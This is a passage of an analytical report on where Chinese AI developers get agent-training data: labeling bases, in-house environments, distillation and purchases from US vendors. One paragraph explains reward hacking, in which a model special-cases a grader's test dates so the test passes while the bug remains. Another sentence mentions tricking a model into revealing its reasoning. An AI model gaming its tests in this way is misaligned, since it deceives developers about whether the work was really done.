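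On this evidence, the bases were probably not a major source of agent-training data by late 2026, though a few teams could be making some without outsiders knowing. That fits a comment by Zhang Xianghong, a professor on the state's expert committee on data, who told a 2026 conference that AI companies mostly collect data themselves for their own use (环球网, 2026, *张向宏:大力发展数据工厂 为人工智能提供充足“燃料”*).

### Quality, empty seats and inflated figures

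No independent body seems to have audited the bases. Existing criticism comes from officials and advisers, who support the programme and want it to improve. Zhang said that most high-quality datasets still come from small workshops and that specialist data is scarce, which leaves China's large models with much the same abilities. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局：第九屆數字中國建設峰會4月底福州舉行* (2026), NDA head Liu Liehong acknowledged in March 2026 that dataset building had been small-scale and scattered. CAICT's study, written under the NDA's guidance and with help from labeling companies, lists shortages of skilled workers, technical innovation and good platforms.

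Another possible weakness is that the pilot cities don't know who wants their data. 钛媒体's *国家数据局召开数据标注先行先试工作座谈会* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the NDA told them to survey the companies connected with their projects and map which datasets these companies need. The NDA also told them to judge their work by how well it performs in use, register labeled datasets in a national system and track what happens to those that pass a quality test. It would hardly have needed to ask for the map two years after the Opinions if the cities already knew the demand. Some of the 119 PB may therefore have no regular user, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

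Information on idle capacity is just as scarce. Local governments advertise the number of workstations they have built but seldom how many are occupied. Subsidies can add to idle capacity. Haikou's draft policy of July 2024 offered labeling companies with at least 200 seats 10,000 yuan per seat per year for up to two years, plus 2,000 yuan per seat per year towards rent for three years. A company with exactly 200 seats would receive 2.4 million yuan a year while it received both subsidies. Unless the city checks whether the seats are occupied, a company has a reason to install more than it needs.

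Guizhou rewards revenue instead. One company received 1 million yuan when its income from labeling first passed 30 million, and another received 3 million yuan when it passed 100 million. The province checks claims automatically against government records and pays without an application. These checks should make it harder to invent sales, but a company close to a threshold could still count other data services as labeling. There is no evidence that either company did so.

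By the end of September 2025, the seven bases had led to about 16.3 billion yuan of "related" output, according to 王. *推动模数共振,国家数据局提出加大对行业高质量数据集投入* (环球网, 2026) cites estimates by Accenture and others that put China's whole market for AI training datasets at 12.29 billion yuan in 2025. Seven cities could hardly have sold more than the whole country, so the official figure isn't a measure of what labeling firms earned. It may cover several years, or it may include products that other companies made with the data.

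The cities' own targets are also hard to reconcile with the headline total. Changsha aimed for more than 2,500 terabytes of labeled data by 2026, and Hefei for 3,000 by the end of 2027. These targets add up to 5.5 PB, less than 5 percent of the 119 PB reported for all seven cities. If both cities had only just met their targets, the other five would need to average almost 23 PB each, about nine times Changsha's goal. Perhaps one or two cities process very large amounts of driving video, or Changsha and Hefei exceeded their targets many times over. The targets may also cover only finished datasets for particular industries, while the national total includes everything that labelers handle. A breakdown by city would help explain the gap, but the NDA does not seem to have published one.

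## How much agent-training data do Chinese developers make themselves?

If the labeling bases supply little agent-training data, the developers probably make much of it themselves. The fullest account by an outsider comes from Nathan Lambert, an American who leads post-training (the training after a model's first pass through bulk text) at the Allen Institute for AI. In spring 2026 he visited most of the leading Chinese developers and asked where their training environments came from.

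### What the visitors heard

In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert writes that he wanted to know whether Chinese developers bought environments from the same American companies as Anthropic and OpenAI, or from Chinese equivalents. People told him that the Chinese data industry's products were relatively poor, so it was often better to build environments in-house. Researchers spend "meaningful time" on this, and bigger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba can have their own labeling teams to help.

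Lambert sees this as part of a wider preference for owning technology over renting it. The delivery company Meituan and the consumer electronics maker Xiaomi both train general-purpose language models, and he thinks similar American companies would buy a service instead.

He put it more bluntly to Grace Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, summing up what he had heard as "quality is bad, we don't really have access, we do some in-house". The lack of access suggests that some developers build their own environments only because they can't get better ones. A researcher in Beijing told Shao that American developers often buy specialised datasets under exclusive contracts. Chinese developers, the researcher said, wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This is one unnamed person's account, but it implies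 that Chinese developers both make and buy data.

AI companies in both China and the United States use large in-house labeling teams. Tencent's interns in Chengdu work for one, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own to rely less on vendors such as Surge and Mercor and avoid paying their margins. Elon Musk's xAI has hired its own tutors for its models from the start. But American companies can also buy from a large market of specialist vendors, which Chinese researchers say they lack at home.

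Lambert's evidence is limited. The trip lasted from 26 April to 4 May 2026, according to Interconnected (2026), a newsletter by another member of the group. Lambert made six visits in Beijing in 36 hours and left before the group reached MiniMax. He told Shao that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in on the meetings, and that some researchers had their managers present. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by a third traveller, says the group generally met only a few people at each company, all trying to make a good impression. One of the people they met told a Beijing newspaper anonymously that the visit was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

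A reader who claimed to work at one of these companies commented under Lambert's article that rivalry between the developers is real, and that Lambert may have missed it because "people did not want to show it to a visitor". He could have missed contracts with American vendors for the same reason. His hosts may also not have known about such contracts, since he noticed that Chinese researchers tended to treat business questions as somebody else's job, whereas Americans in the field followed everything from data sellers to fundraising.

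The travellers' accounts also come from a single trip, and Dagher relies on Lambert, quoting him as finding "almost no data industry" in China, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Neither Lambert nor China Chatbot names ByteDance among the companies they visited, so the remark about its labeling team may have come from competitors, although both lists are incomplete.

Still, the claim that researchers build many of their own environments is credible. Several competing companies gave a technically expert visitor much the same answer, and they had little reason to make it up, since complaining about Chinese vendors does nothing to promote Chinese AI. But a visitor could hardly find out by asking researchers how large a share this is, compared with the more than $500 million a year that the top six developers reportedly spend with American data companies.

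### How a bug report becomes a training task

Developers can most easily make their own training data for programming, because volunteers have already done most of the work. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, stores both the finished programs and the history of how people repaired them.

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program counts one day between 28 February and 1 March 2024 instead of two, although 2024 was a leap year. A volunteer sends in a correction, known as a pull request, with a short test that runs the program on those dates and checks that the answer is 2. The report can serve as the instruction for a training task, the faulty version of the program as the environment, and the test as the grader.

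A developer can turn thousands of these histories into tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel explain the method through the SWE-rebench pipeline:

1. The software discards most of the pull requests. It keeps those that the program's maintainers accepted, that describe the problem well enough and that add or change a test.
2. A language model works out how to run the old program. It reads the installation files and writes a recipe listing the version of the programming language, the commands that install supporting software, and the command that runs the tests.
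3. The pipeline rebuilds the program in a container, a sealed-off software environment, and runs the tests before and after the volunteer's correction. At least one test must fail beforehand, every failing test must pass afterwards, and no test that used to pass may break.

The model in training receives the report and the faulty program but not the correction. It reads, edits and runs the code, and scores a point if the tests pass.

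Fewer than 5 percent of the pull requests pass these steps, so developers also create bugs themselves. SWE-smith, another automated pipeline, adds bugs to working programs. A language model may add a subtle error to one function, or a simple script may swap the two branches of an if-else statement. Other methods undo a past correction or combine several small bugs into one hard task. SWE-smith keeps a bug only if it breaks an existing test. Kourabi and Patel expect leading developers to use both approaches, and private as well as public code.

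Models can reward-hack these tests too. In the calendar example, the model could add a line that returns 2 for those dates and leave the leap-year error for all others. Developers can reduce the risk with more tests, but someone has to write them or check the ones a model has written.

The method doesn't work for legal advice or hospital administration, which have no public archive like GitHub. A Chinese developer that wants an agent for office work has to create the workplace, the tasks and the graders. Lambert told Shao that he expects the leading American developers to pull ahead in law, healthcare and finance, because he can't see Chinese developers paying experts hundreds of dollars an hour.

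### What DeepSeek has disclosed

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published in December, describes how the company made some of its agent-training data. DeepSeek matched bug reports on GitHub with the pull requests that fixed them and used an automated agent to set up the software each task needed. This produced the 24,667 coding tasks that Kourabi and Patel report.

For other kinds of agent work, DeepSeek generated synthetic data. It reports creating more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 complex prompts. It trained specialist models in six fields, three of them for agents (general tasks, coding, and searching for information). For the agent tasks, it used rules to check the outcome, much as the calendar test does.

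DeepSeek also disclosed that its computing budget for post-training was more than 10 percent of the amount used for pre-training. Kourabi and Patel put the share for Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5 percent in January 2026. The two figures may not cover the same work, but they suggest that leading Chinese developers differed considerably in how much computing they devoted to post-training relative to pre-training.

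*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the company's next generation of models. DeepSeek again trained separate specialist models, this time in fields that include mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. It also added "agentic data" late in the bulk training, before post-training. The paper does not define the term, which probably means recordings of agents at work.

The report gives the most detail about DeepSeek's infrastructure. DeepSeek built a platform of sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a model can run commands without damaging anything else. A single cluster runs hundreds of thousands of them at once. Some handle quick calculations, while others are complete virtual machines that can run any operating system, which would be useful for simulating an office worker's computer. The platform records every command and its result so that engineers can resume an interrupted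 run or replay an old one. Because these logs record the model's attempts, DeepSeek could also train later models on them, though it does not mention doing so.

If each sandbox hosted one attempt an hour, 200,000 sandboxes could run 128 attempts at each of the 24,667 coding tasks from the previous generation in about 16 hours, provided DeepSeek had enough AI chips to run the model that fast. A developer with this much capacity either repeats its tasks many times or needs many more of them. The number of sandboxes doesn't show which is true of DeepSeek, and the company also uses the platform for testing.

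DeepSeek's account of V4's post-training doesn't give the number of tasks or environments, though the V3.2 report included such numbers in its introduction. Two reports are too few to establish a trend, and DeepSeek may have preferred to write about its new architecture. But with figures for only one model, analysts can't track how DeepSeek's stock of environments changes from one model to the next.

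DeepSeek discloses a little more about human labeling. For tasks with answers that no rule can check, such as writing a good report on an investment strategy, developers traditionally trained a separate scoring model on many people's judgements. For V4, DeepSeek instead wrote or collected rubrics and trained the model itself to score attempts against them, as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It does not say how many people supplied the annotations, whether they were employees, or who wrote the rubrics.

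If the description is accurate, it supports CAICT's argument that DeepSeek has less need of traditional labeling. However, a model that grades its own output during training may reward its own recurring errors, and the developer would need some independent human judgement to notice.

Other Chinese developers have also shown parts of their training infrastructure. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, could run more than 10,000 environments at once, according to Kourabi and Patel. Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, has released AWorld, a framework for training agents, and AReal, a set of tools for reinforcement learning. An overview by Interconnects lists both among the open projects of the group's AI laboratory, alongside models that operate a computer. Outsiders can inspect this software to see which kinds of environment it can handle, but it doesn't include a record of the environments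 its makers used themselves.

### Learning from another developer's model

A developer can also get training data by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. For an agent, the developer might send a task to a stronger model through its API, the paid channel that gives software access to the model, and get back a command, such as one to open a file. The developer would run the command in its own sandbox and send back the result, repeating the exchange until the task is finished. If the grader approved the outcome, the developer would keep the recording and train its own model to imitate it.

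This gives the developer a supply of successful attempts, which replaces only part of what a vendor sells. The developer still needs an environment, a task and a grader, although it can use the stronger model to help write them.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that distillation makes up for the weakness of China's data industry. In Dagher's account of the argument, Chinese developers collect the outputs of American models because they can't get enough good data at home. Doing so "spares Chinese developers' own limited compute for other uses" and lets China follow the leaders even faster.

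Using an American model to make the recordings can greatly reduce the computing a developer needs. If a developer wants one successful recording for each of 25,000 tasks and its own model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts, it would need about 1.25 million attempts. An American model that succeeds half the time would need about 50,000, and those attempts would run on an American company's chips.

A model trained to imitate recordings of another model sees one good way of doing each task and few of its own mistakes. The recorded answers also leave out much of the reasoning behind them. Lambert distinguishes between two practices that are both called "distillation". An ordinary customer pays for a model's final output, which is a fairly indirect way to learn from it. Someone who tricks the model into revealing its full reasoning gets much better training material, but this is much closer to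 theft.

Lambert told Shao that he doesn't know how much of each goes on. Anthropic has published evidence against Chinese developers, but he thinks it does not show copying on a mass scale. Lambert has a stake in this, because academic researchers use distillation all the time and he fears that a broad ban would hurt them. So do Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and Dagher, who wants tighter controls on data for China.

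Chinese developers use American models. Lambert found that nearly all the AI developers he met were enthusiastic about Anthropic's Claude, although it is nominally banned in China, and China Chatbot met technicians using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build their own models. Every session with such a tool produces a record of a strong agent working on a real task. An employer could save these records and train on them for little more than the price of the subscriptions. Neither Lambert nor China Chatbot reports that any company does this.

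The word "distillation" can also mislead readers of Chinese technical reports. It is central to how DeepSeek made V4, but there it means something else. The company had more than ten specialist models and wanted to combine their abilities in one. The combined model, the student, writes its own answer to a question. At each step, training compares how likely the student thought each possible next word was with how likely a specialist, the teacher, thought it was. The measure of their disagreement is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

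D(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p(word) × ln[p(word) / q(word)]

Here p is the student's probability for a word, q is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If only two words are possible, and the student gives them 60 and 40 percent while the teacher gives them 10 and 90, the divergence is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.44, or about 0.75. Training reduces the divergence, which is zero when the two agree.

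To calculate this, DeepSeek needs the teacher's probability for every entry in a vocabulary of about 128,000 word fragments. American companies don't give API customers that much information, so the teachers have to be models whose weights DeepSeek holds, and the company describes training them itself. This part of V4's training therefore isn't evidence of copying from American models, but it doesn't rule out copying at other points. *DeepSeek-V3.2* mentions using "different models" to generate training examples. These are probably DeepSeek's own specialist models, but the phrase could also include other developers' models.

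The company that runs the teacher model holds the best evidence of distillation. Anthropic, for example, can see which accounts send long series of similar tasks, what the tasks are and how often they arrive. Outside analysts see none of this unless Anthropic publishes it. An analyst looking for a purchase of agent-training data would at most find a bill for ordinary use of a chatbot or coding tool, possibly in a reseller's name.

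### What in-house work leaves in view

When a developer makes its own data, there is no seller, contract or delivery for outsiders to discover. At the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain report for most tasks on the American market, DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks would have cost between $4.9 million and $49 million. The lower figure is the better guide, because tasks that software extracts from GitHub are probably worth less than those that vendors build by hand. DeepSeek made the tasks itself, so it paid for salaries and computing, which don't appear in its accounts as agent-training data.

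DeepSeek itself wrote about these tasks, while much of what the public knows about OpenAI's environments comes from outsiders such as Kourabi and Patel. In this respect, an analyst can learn more about how some Chinese developers train agents than about how their American competitors do.

Analysts can also learn from open models, because anyone with enough hardware can run one and test which programs it handles well and how long it can work before it loses track of the task. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, reports that by DeepSeek's own measurements the model solves 74.2 percent of the problems in Deep-SWE, a software-engineering test, up from 54.4 percent for its predecessor. The gain suggests that the company did a lot of further agent training, although other improvements could have contributed. The score doesn't show whether DeepSeek made the training material, bought it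 or distilled it.

People are another source of information. *DeepSeek-V4* names more than 200 researchers and engineers and marks the ten who have left. An analyst could follow them to their next employers or read what they publish, though the list doesn't show who worked on environments. According to Interconnected, interns in their twenties do much of the work at leading developers, and most are doctoral students who stay for one or two years with full access to data and computing. Many are constantly on the social network X. A company that depends on people who will soon return to a university or join a competitor will find it hard to keep the general outline of its methods secret, though the details may be easier to protect.

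Technical reports are seriously incomplete evidence. DeepSeek's accounts of its data don't name a supplier, so readers can't tell which environments it bought and which it made. They also don't state how much human work went into the graders. The company chooses what to publish and when, and outsiders can't check its numbers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* appeared only after its 1,800 environments had been used in training.

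Publishing is also voluntary, and developers do it mostly for commercial reasons. A researcher at Moonshot told China Chatbot that without open source "no-one knows who we are". Lambert thinks open models are the only practical way for Chinese developers to win influence in America, where few large companies would sign a contract with them. Richard Bian of Ant Group's laboratory told Interconnects that openness is the sensible strategy for a company that joined the race late. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) predicts that DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, will keep releasing its weights.

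These motives could weaken if Chinese developers caught up or the government limited the release of weights. Even if neither happens, a developer could keep releasing models but stop describing their training data, since customers need only the model.

An international agreement against building agents would make this problem worse. Developers now describe their agent training because it impresses customers and recruits, but a developer that intended to cheat would leave out any description that could prove a violation. The reports are therefore better evidence of current training than of a future covert programme. Their disappearance might be a clue, but a company could say that it stopped publishing to protect trade secrets.

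ByteDance already keeps its leading models closed. Lambert calls it the only Chinese developer at the frontier that does, and all the others told him they feared ByteDance. Its chatbot, Doubao, has about 345 million monthly users, according to China Chatbot. ByteDance appears to have its own labeling staff, and it also buys data services from ONTIME DATA, which has a centre in Datong. Analysts can judge how capable ByteDance's agents are by using its products, but to find out how it trains them, they would have to rely on job advertisements, former employees and whatever its suppliers let slip.

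## What do Chinese developers buy from American data vendors, and who finds out?

Chinese developers also buy training data from the American companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic. The law does not require the sellers to report these sales, and most of what the public knows about the sales comes from an investigation by Anna Tong that Forbes published on 5 August 2026.

### The vendors and their customers

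Tong obtained documents showing that the American vendors Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing work for large Chinese technology groups as well as American developers. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary in Forbes BiH, the magazine's Bosnian edition, names Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the customers. Some of the contracts are for "off-the-shelf" datasets, which a vendor makes once and sells to several buyers.

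In the summer of 2026, sales teams from the biggest vendors went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet American developers. Instead they found Chinese developers with lists of data they wanted to buy, according to *The $500M Side Door*, an issue of the newsletter Roko's Basilisk that retells Tong's investigation. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

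This request is the closest public match to the warning sign described at the start, because a Chinese developer told sellers what it wanted its models to learn. A company that meant to build only narrow tools would have little use for data on self-improving AI. However, it's unclear whether any vendor filled the order, and "self-improving" could mean something as modest as a model that adjusts its own training scripts.

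AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Chinese customers provided about 2 percent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Mercor has hired a manager for the region. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, has travelled to China to meet executives at AI developers. Mercor declined to comment, while Surge and AfterQuery said they do not disclose their customers. Roko's Basilisk reports that none of the three denied doing business with Chinese developers.

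Kourabi and Patel had already written in January 2026 that they thought Surge was selling to Moonshot and to Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. They believed that access to these environments "played a huge part" in the improvement of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They didn't publish their evidence, and the models' abilities can't show whether Surge was the supplier. A model that has become better at spreadsheets has probably practised on spreadsheets, but it would behave in much the same way whether Surge or Moonshot's own engineers had built the practice spreadsheets.

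ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, followed up Tong's work in November with *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, which links at least nine American vendors to Chinese developers. Its reporters saw data showing that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, and an unnamed source at a Chinese developer told them that their company buys from Mercor. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes had already described messages suggesting a purchase arrangement between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but had not identified the product.

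| Vendor | Chinese customers named | Product | Revenue from China | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Alibaba, Tencent | Software-engineering environments (Alibaba) | About 2 percent of its total | Forbes; ChinaTalk |
| Surge AI | Tencent, Moonshot, Z.ai | RL environments | Unknown | Forbes; Kourabi and Patel |
| AfterQuery | Unclear | Unclear | At least $50 million a year | Forbes |
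| Turing | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | Forbes |
| Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint, Invisible | Unclear | Varies | Unknown | ChinaTalk |

The nine cases vary in strength. EconoTimes points out that the type of work and the evidence differ by vendor, and that the list does not show that all nine sold RL environments.

Mercor also advertises what its data can do for Chinese models. In a guide of 1 September, it reported that its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5 further. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the share that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. This doesn't prove that Alibaba bought the data, because Alibaba publishes the model's weights and Mercor could have trained it without Alibaba's involvement. The same is true of Mercor's experiment with GLM-4.7. An American vendor that wants to demonstrate its data in public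 needs an open model, and many of the best ones are Chinese.

### Testing the $500 million estimate

Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. Two entrepreneurs in the labeling business gave the magazine that figure, and they relied on executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

An executive at Tencent may know what Tencent pays but would have to guess what its five competitors spend. The two entrepreneurs may have heard the same guess. Their industry is also raising a lot of money. Mercor was seeking a valuation of about $20 billion and Surge at least $25 billion, and a large Chinese market helps to justify such valuations.

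Others have repeated the figure without adding evidence for it, so they are not independent sources. Dagher puts the spending at "over" $500 million, slightly stronger than the "roughly" in most accounts of Tong's report. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) takes the number from an advocacy group, Consumer Action for a Strong Economy (CASE), which took it from Forbes.

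The estimate can be partly checked against the vendors' revenue. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. If half of that came in the second quarter, a 2 percent Chinese share would be about $6 million for the quarter, or $25 million a year. At the annualized revenue rate of $2 billion that Townhall cites, it would be $40 million a year. The true figure is probably between the two, since a full quarter at the higher rate would leave only $114 million for the first three months of the year. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million gives a total of $75 million to $90 million, or 15 to 18 percent of the estimate.

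The other seven vendors, and any that reporters have missed, would have to account for the remaining $410 million or more. Surge, the only one whose size outsiders have estimated with any confidence, is unlikely to account for all of it. Kourabi and Patel believed in January that Surge's total revenue was close to $1 billion a year and that vendors earned most of their money from Western developers. Surge may have grown a lot since then, but Chinese sales of $400 million would still be a surprisingly large part of its business.

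A second calculation makes the estimate look more reasonable. If the $500 million were spread evenly across the 54 possible pairs of nine vendors and six developers, each pair would account for about $9.3 million a year, or $2.3 million a quarter. Barber and Denain heard that contracts in this market often run to six or seven figures a quarter, so the total would not require unusually large deals. But it would require nearly every vendor to sell to nearly every developer, or some customers to buy far more than the average.

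The estimate is possible, but a total of $200 million would fit the known facts about as well. Even at $500 million, each developer would spend an average of $83 million a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments alone.

The total also covers labeling services other than agent-training data, according to EconoTimes, which notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. Some of the money may pay for experts to write model answers or compare a chatbot's replies. If half of it, $250 million, goes on tasks for agents at $200 to $2,000 each, it would buy between 125,000 and 1.25 million tasks a year. Foody thought a single leading developer might take 600,000 a year from Mercor, so the six Chinese developers together could be buying anywhere from a fifth of that number to twice as many.

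### Why a developer that can build would also buy

The researchers Lambert met in China told him they often build their own environments and lack access to the best data. This is hard to reconcile with $83 million a year per developer, but both could be true.

Tens of thousands of coding tasks extracted by software cost little, while a few thousand legal or financial tasks made by experienced professionals can cost millions of dollars. A developer could therefore truthfully tell a visitor that it makes most of its environments itself and still spend more on American ones than on its own.

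The visitors may also have met the wrong people. China Chatbot's incomplete list of hosts omits Tencent and ByteDance, whose executives supplied the estimate. It includes Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have each since featured in reports about American vendors, but the researchers there may not have handled the purchases.

Developers can also buy material that is hard to produce in-house. According to ChinaTalk, vendors of coding environments spend heavily on companies' private code, including records of each bug and how an engineer fixed it. DeepSeek's method can't use this material because it relies on public GitHub projects. Many public fixes may also be in a model's early training data, so an unpublished bug is a better test of whether the model can solve a problem it hasn't memorized.

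Above all, a buyer can avoid bad environments. A model trained with a faulty grader learns the wrong habits, and its developer may notice only after using the computing power. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers have asked for exactly the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI buy because they know these work. It cites research suggesting that models spend more than 70 percent of the time in this kind of training attempting tasks. Discarding a bad environment wastes those attempts, which hurts Chinese developers more than American ones because running a model needs fast memory and Chinese chips are short of it.

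Vendors have good reasons to resell their datasets. A finished dataset costs almost nothing to copy, and it loses value as models improve. The researcher in Beijing who spoke to Shao said that Chinese developers pay a tenth of the original price or less once an exclusive contract expires. If one American developer paid $1 million for a dataset and six Chinese developers later paid $100,000 each, the vendor would earn another $600,000 for very little work.

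Exclusive contracts don't entirely prevent this kind of borrowing. A vendor that isn't allowed to resell its replica of PowerPoint can still build a similar one for a Chinese client and avoid the mistakes it made the first time. Surge's website offers "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

### How outsiders learned of the sales

Outsiders now know that the trade exists and can name several sellers and buyers. They know much less about individual sales.

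Six Chinese companies have been named as buyers: Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai. They may not be the same six that the $500 million estimate covers. DeepSeek is not among them, which fits its accounts of making its own tasks, although it may have made purchases that haven't leaked. The product is clearest for Mercor's sale to Alibaba, described as "software-engineering environments", but that could mean short bug fixes or projects that take days. Nobody has published the number of tasks, how the graders work or the price. The amounts that have emerged cover a vendor's whole Chinese business or the whole market. No public account seems to establish the seller, buyer, product and quantity for any single sale.

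Most of this information came from people inside the trade. Forbes relied on documents, messages and the two entrepreneurs, and ChinaTalk on sales data and a source at a Chinese developer. Some of it came from sellers, who have hired staff for the region and met customers in China. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as clients, but its sources are two people with knowledge of the plan, not an announcement.

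Stolen files might also show who a vendor's customers are. Hackers broke into Mercor in the spring of 2026, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats the breach as a threat to America's lead in specialised data. But analysts can hardly count on such thefts, and a buyer that wanted to hide its purchases could insist that the vendor keep its name out of the files.

The vendor knows far more than any of these outsiders. Its staff discuss with the customer which skills the model lacks, how hard the tasks should be and what counts as success. According to Kourabi and Patel, several American developers largely stopped using Scale AI after Meta absorbed most of it in 2025, because they did not want Meta to see which data they were asking for. If data orders reveal that much about a developer's plans, a vendor with Chinese customers would learn as much about theirs.

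No authority tracks what Chinese developers buy from American data vendors. Chip makers need a licence to export their most advanced products to China, so the government has a record of what they ask to sell, but data vendors can send a dataset abroad as a file without telling anyone. The vendors are also private companies, so they don't publish annual accounts that break down revenue by country.

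The public learns of a sale late and by chance. Kourabi and Patel wrote about Surge's environments only after Moonshot and Z.ai had released the models supposedly trained on them. Tong's investigation appeared about seven months later. The delay matters as much as the missing details to anyone hoping to use purchases as an early warning, because the training may be over before the sale is known.

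### Dagher's plan to stop the sales

According to Roko's Basilisk, the American vendor Scale AI voluntarily withdrew from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 for national security reasons, while its competitors kept selling. Scale lost a customer, but Chinese developers still had suppliers. Mercor gets about 91 percent of its gross revenue from a few AI developers and pays most of the money to its contractors, so it has a strong reason to sell the same dataset again.

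Dagher therefore wants the government to act and thinks it could extend an existing rule. In February 2024, President Biden declared China's bulk acquisition of Americans' personal data a national security threat under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign business in an emergency. The Justice Department then wrote the Data Security Program, in force since April 2025, which forbids data brokers to sell Americans' locations or genetic data in bulk to Chinese companies. Violators face civil and criminal penalties.

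The program covers only data about people. Section 202.249 of the rule excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", even if it is a trade secret. The program therefore does not cover a copy of Slack, a list of bugs or a rubric for grading a legal memo.

Dagher wants a new presidential order and a new rule on "covered AI development services". The Justice Department would list the kinds of data covered, including expert-written reasoning and RL environments, and the Chinese developers barred from buying them. Vendors would be liable for selling to an unlisted buyer if they ignored obvious signs of who it really was or what it wanted the data for.

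He gives two reasons. The first is that American vendors have know-how that others can't quickly copy. His example is Mercor, which had 256 former consultants, bankers and lawyers spend five to ten days each building simulated firms with files and working software. The second is that Chinese developers would have to use scarce computing power to replace what they buy, leaving less for training. Vendors now use large models to generate and check data, and Mercor spends more on running models than on its staff.

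Dagher argues that restrictions on these sales could be enforced, even though files are easy to copy and send, because the vendors have only a few well-known customers, the government already restricts other data, and people would report violations for money. Under existing law, a whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties from an IEEPA case, paid from a $300 million fund.

These replies apply best to the largest vendors. Four companies may hold most of the market, but five of the nine vendors that ChinaTalk found are not among the four in Tong's investigation. Many sellers of environments have fewer than 20 employees. They could easily miss a front company and might not have a lawyer to warn them. The reward also works better for a salesperson, who knows the customer, than for a doctor who writes rubrics for an off-the-shelf dataset and may have no idea who will buy it.

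The rule would leave a bigger gap for off-the-shelf datasets. To avoid conflict with the First Amendment, and with a law that exempts "informational materials" from IEEPA, Dagher would apply it to data that a vendor makes as a service to a customer's specifications, and leave out open datasets that anyone can use. A private dataset that a vendor designs for an American developer and later sells unchanged to Tencent is not open to the public, but the vendor did not make it to Tencent's specifications either. The vendor's lawyers could argue that it is closer to a book than to a service. Forbes found Chinese developers buying datasets like these, which are also the cheapest for vendors to keep selling.

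Sean Cai, a consultant on AI data, told Forbes that a ban would harm American open-source work because only the two or three richest developers could afford their own networks of experts. His argument depends on how much the vendors need their Chinese customers. Mercor would lose 2 percent of its revenue, which it could easily absorb. AfterQuery reportedly earns half of its $100 million in revenue from China and might have to raise its prices or shrink, which would hurt smaller American customers. Cai works in the industry, but these figures suggest that a ban would do real damage to some vendors, though little to the largest.

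Contractors in dozens of countries write the tasks and rubrics, which creates a further difficulty. Roko's Basilisk warns that a rule might have to define which kinds of professional expertise a citizen may sell abroad. Dagher's version restricts companies, so an American lawyer would not need a licence to advise a Chinese client. But unless the rule also covered direct contracts, a Chinese developer could hire the same lawyer directly.

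Washington has done little so far. On 30 August 2026, shortly before Dagher published his proposal, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quoted Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as telling the New York Post that companies must stop working for China if they want government contracts. Surge has worked for the Army and the Air Force, and the Pentagon lists Tencent as a "Chinese military company", which Tencent disputes. In October, CASE called for targeted limits on sales and more scrutiny of federal contractors with Chinese customers. No agency appears to have proposed a rule, and Mercor's plans for an Asian office suggest that it does not expect one soon.

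McCaul's condition would be narrower than Dagher's ban but simpler to apply. A vendor could keep its Chinese customers if it gave up government work. To enforce the condition, an agency would have to ask bidders who else they sell to, which would give officials their first list of some of the buyers.

### Would a ban push the trade out of sight?

Outsiders have learned much of what they know about the trade because it is legal. Without fear of prosecution, Tencent could bring its list to Seoul, Mercor could hire a manager for the region, and a Chinese buyer could tell ChinaTalk whom it bought from. Under Dagher's rule, sellers who kept trading, and their customers, would have strong reason to hide it.

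A ban would also create new evidence, because the Justice Department could demand records and question staff, and a prosecution would put details of a sale into court papers. But investigators would hold most of this information, and outside analysts would see only the cases that became public. They would probably learn more about a few illegal sales and less about the rest.

A ban would push buyers from American vendors to Chinese ones, which are already competing for the business. Kourabi and Patel reported in January that Chinese investors were trying to build domestic rivals that could undercut Western prices. If all the spending in Forbes's estimate moved to Chinese vendors, it would add roughly 30 percent to what Accenture and others estimated for China's whole market in 2025.

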